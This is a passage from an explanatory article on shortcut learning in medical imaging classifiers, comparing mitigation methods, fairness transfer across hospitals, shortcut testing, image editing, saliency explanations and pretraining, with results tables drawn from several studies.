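where each *L* is a cross-entropy loss and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The minus sign rewards the network for features that make the second classifier fail.

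Feature disentanglement splits the network's summary of an image into one part for the disease and another for sex. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the parts. Müller and Berens tried several measures of dependence, including distance correlation and mutual information. Distance correlation is zero only if the parts are independent, while mutual information requires an additional network to estimate it.

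They tested the networks on CheXpert's standard test images and on an inverted set, in which 95% of the cases were of kinds that were rare in training. The table also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease features; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training method | AUC, standard test | AUC, inverted test | Sex recovered | Training time |
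|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Breaking the association restored nearly all the lost performance on the inverted test, which strongly supports the shortcut explanation in a case where the researchers had created the shortcut. Rebalancing alone, the simplest method, produced most of the improvement. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with distance correlation, but on these X-rays the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The combination helped more in a second task, finding drusen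 (deposits under the retina) in eye scans with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut, where the inverted AUC was 0.98, against 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

None of the test sets kept the strong association from the training data, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy these methods lose at a hospital where the shortcut still works. By the earlier marker calculation, the loss could be 15 correct diagnoses per 100 patients. In two of the three tasks, one of which used handwritten digits, the methods helped little at moderate levels of confounding and showed a clear benefit only when the shortcut matched the label in about 90% of cases or more.

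### When the source and the label coincide

All of these methods depend on the exceptions, and the rarer these are, the more often rebalancing has to repeat the same few images. With 10,000 images and a 98% match, each of the two groups of exceptions would have 100 images, and each image would have to appear 49 times. A network can memorise 100 images, so trying to remove a shortcut this way can lead to overfitting.

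With a perfect match, as in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset I, there is nothing to repeat. The source and the label are then the same variable under two names. If *Z* stands for the features the network extracts,

I(Z; source) = I(Z; label)

Adversarial training cannot achieve its goal of bringing the left side to zero while keeping the right side high. A network that fully satisfied the penalty could not diagnose anything. Disentanglement fails for the same reason, because two parts of a summary that each predict the same variable can't be independent.

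The developer has to bring in information from outside the dataset, because no calculation on the original images and labels can supply it. Images of COVID-19 patients from the source of the negative images would help, as would images of healthy patients from the source of the positive ones. Lung outlines drawn by people also help, because they rule out any solution that relies on the background.

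### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

A correction can work on the development data and still fail elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. They measured fairness gaps, which are differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex or race. Networks that encoded more information about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they used this information as a shortcut.

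Methods such as reweighting and adversarial training narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups of patients from the original source, with little loss of overall accuracy. But when the researchers tested the networks on data from other hospitals, the ones that had been fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest. These methods equalise error rates for a particular mix of scanners, diseases and labelling practices. If a new hospital takes most of its older patients' X-rays on a portable machine, the scores for that group can shift and the gap can reopen.

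The networks that were fairest at new hospitals were often those that encoded the least information about the patient's group. Developers can measure this encoding before deployment, and the pattern fits the shortcut explanation better than a complete failure to transfer would have. However, encoding is not a reliable sign of harm in a single model. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, the rebalanced network still encoded sex to some extent, but it did almost as well on the inverted test as the networks that had nearly eliminated that encoding.

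### Shortcut testing and edited X-rays

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test directly for harm from shortcuts by varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute, such as the patient's age. They train a network to predict both a disease and age, then strengthen or reverse the training signal from the age task to produce a series of networks that encode age to different degrees. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding of age, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

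The method works like a dose-response experiment, and it can rule out shortcut learning as well as detect it. Brown and colleagues applied it to X-rays and skin photographs and found cases in which a model was unfair but shortcut learning was not responsible. Removing age information would not have helped in those cases, and the developers would have needed to look at other causes, such as labels or disease severity. The method requires a team to train many networks and to know in advance which attribute to test.

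Researchers can also test a model by editing the images it is given. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to add a chosen disease to a real X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of cases.

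Adding one disease to a normal X-ray raised existing models' predictions for unrelated diseases. For Ark+, a large pretrained model and the least affected of those tested, adding a lung mass moved a patient up by 20 to 58 percentile points for the other findings. The models seem to have partly learned to raise their predictions for every disease when a chest looks abnormal. But the image generator also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when adding most other diseases, and in 92% when adding fluid in the lungs, so some of the higher predictions of an enlarged heart were correct. Higher predictions of a hernia are much harder to explain this way.

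Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on real NIH images and edited ones, and compared it with a public model trained only on real NIH images. The table gives AUCs on held-out NIH patients and on PadChest, the Spanish archive.

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
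| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The average gain was about 0.07 at the NIH and 0.03 on PadChest. If the edited images had helped mainly by removing shortcuts that work only at the NIH, the gain should have been larger on PadChest. The edits may instead have helped by supplying more examples of rare diseases. The two models also came from different teams with different training procedures, so the edits may not account for all of the gain.

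The new network learned to underestimate the risk of one disease when another was present, because each edited image added only one. This is a problem in hospitals, where many patients have several diseases.

### Should hospitals demand explanations?

DeGrave and colleagues, who used saliency maps to find the markers in COVID-19 X-rays, concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own results support this, because the networks passed an internal test despite a flaw that the maps exposed. Teixeira and colleagues added more systematic evidence by averaging their maps over the whole test set instead of picking a few striking examples. Networks trained on full X-rays often focused on the upper corners, where hospitals usually print their lettering.

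In both cases the researchers already suspected a shortcut and could recognise it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. They planted artefacts in images, including medical X-rays, and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective, particularly for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network did not use.

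Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer "false hope" for individual decisions and that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation instead. For example, a saliency map that highlights the lungs may reassure a doctor without good reason.

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, add a second network that compares the classifier's heatmaps with outlines of the lungs, and train the classifier to make the two indistinguishable. They report that its attention became more focused on the lungs. This may well discourage the classifier from using lettering on the image. But once a classifier has been trained to make its heatmaps look right, they are no longer independent evidence that it works properly, and a shortcut inside the lungs would pass the comparison as easily as pneumonia.

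The evidence supports using explanations to search for faults, but not requiring them for approval in place of external tests. There is good reason to investigate a model if its saliency map highlights a hospital's lettering on the image, but a map that highlights the lungs is very little evidence that the model works properly.

### Choosing between seeds and retraining locally

If training can return several equally accurate models, a developer can train a number of them and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This uses D'Amour and colleagues' retraining protocol as a remedy as well as a measurement. It can work only if some of the models avoid the shortcut, which was likely in one case in Müller and Berens's results and unlikely in another.

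They trained each network five times on different parts of the data. With ordinary training, the inverted AUC for drusen averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If such scores are normally distributed, the best of five should reach about 0.91, as good as rebalancing. For pleural effusion, the average was 0.46 and the standard deviation only 0.04, so the best of five would score about 0.51, no better than chance. Drusen are easy to see in clean scans, where the AUC was 0.99, so a network could do well in training with or without the noise pattern. Effusions are harder to recognise, and a network gained more by using the patient's sex. Choosing between versions therefore helps with underspecification but not with a structural conflict. The chosen version also needs a new test on other patients, because selecting it by its stress-test score inflates that score.

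Local retraining adapts a model to the hospital that uses it. Jenny Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared three ways of bringing a COVID-19 screening model to other British hospital trusts. A trust could use the model unchanged, reset its threshold with local data, or continue training it on local patients' data. Continued training worked best, with average AUCs between 0.870 and 0.925.

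Retraining a model on local data doesn't show why it failed there, because retraining adapts it to new patients, machines and definitions of disease all at once. If performance improves, any of these differences could have caused the original failure. The retrained model may also learn a local shortcut, which a test on local data won't expose.

### Pretraining on millions of scans

A hospital with few labelled images can adapt a foundation model instead of training one from scratch. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. The models learned by filling in hidden parts of the scans, which requires no diagnoses. In tests with only 10 labelled training cases, pretraining raised accuracy in outlining organs and tumours by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale of overlap.

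The researchers also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another from a different setting, using seven such pairs. The better pretrained model scored 84.4 on the original data and 74.9 on the new data. A model trained from scratch scored 70.4 on the new data and kept 87.4% of its original performance, which implies an original score of about 80.5. Pretraining therefore raised the score by nearly 4 points in the original setting and 4.5 in the new one, but it reduced the loss between settings only from about 10 points to 9.5.

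These transfer tests did not cover diagnosis, where shortcuts are a greater danger. They are less of a danger in outlining an organ because the model has to follow the organ's edge, and a letter in the corner of the image does not help it do that. In diagnosis and other classification tasks, pretraining raised the average AUC of one model by 0.083 but made the other worse. Harsy and colleagues did not separate the effects of the number, variety and quality of the scans, or check performance in subgroups of patients.

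Kömen and colleagues' experiments on tissue slides had already shown that large pretrained models can retain traces of the hospital a slide came from. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of sex, age and race in the output of pretrained models given chest X-rays. Three of their 13 detection methods gave false alarms every time on random data. Of the other ten, between two and five detected each attribute, depending on the model and the archive. Even when simulated data contained a strong planted signal, only five of the nine reliable methods used detected it, so low agreement does not mean that the information is absent.

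Detecting an attribute in a pretrained model, even with certainty, would not show whether a diagnosis depends on that attribute. A developer who builds on the model therefore has to test the finished classifier on patients for whom the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.
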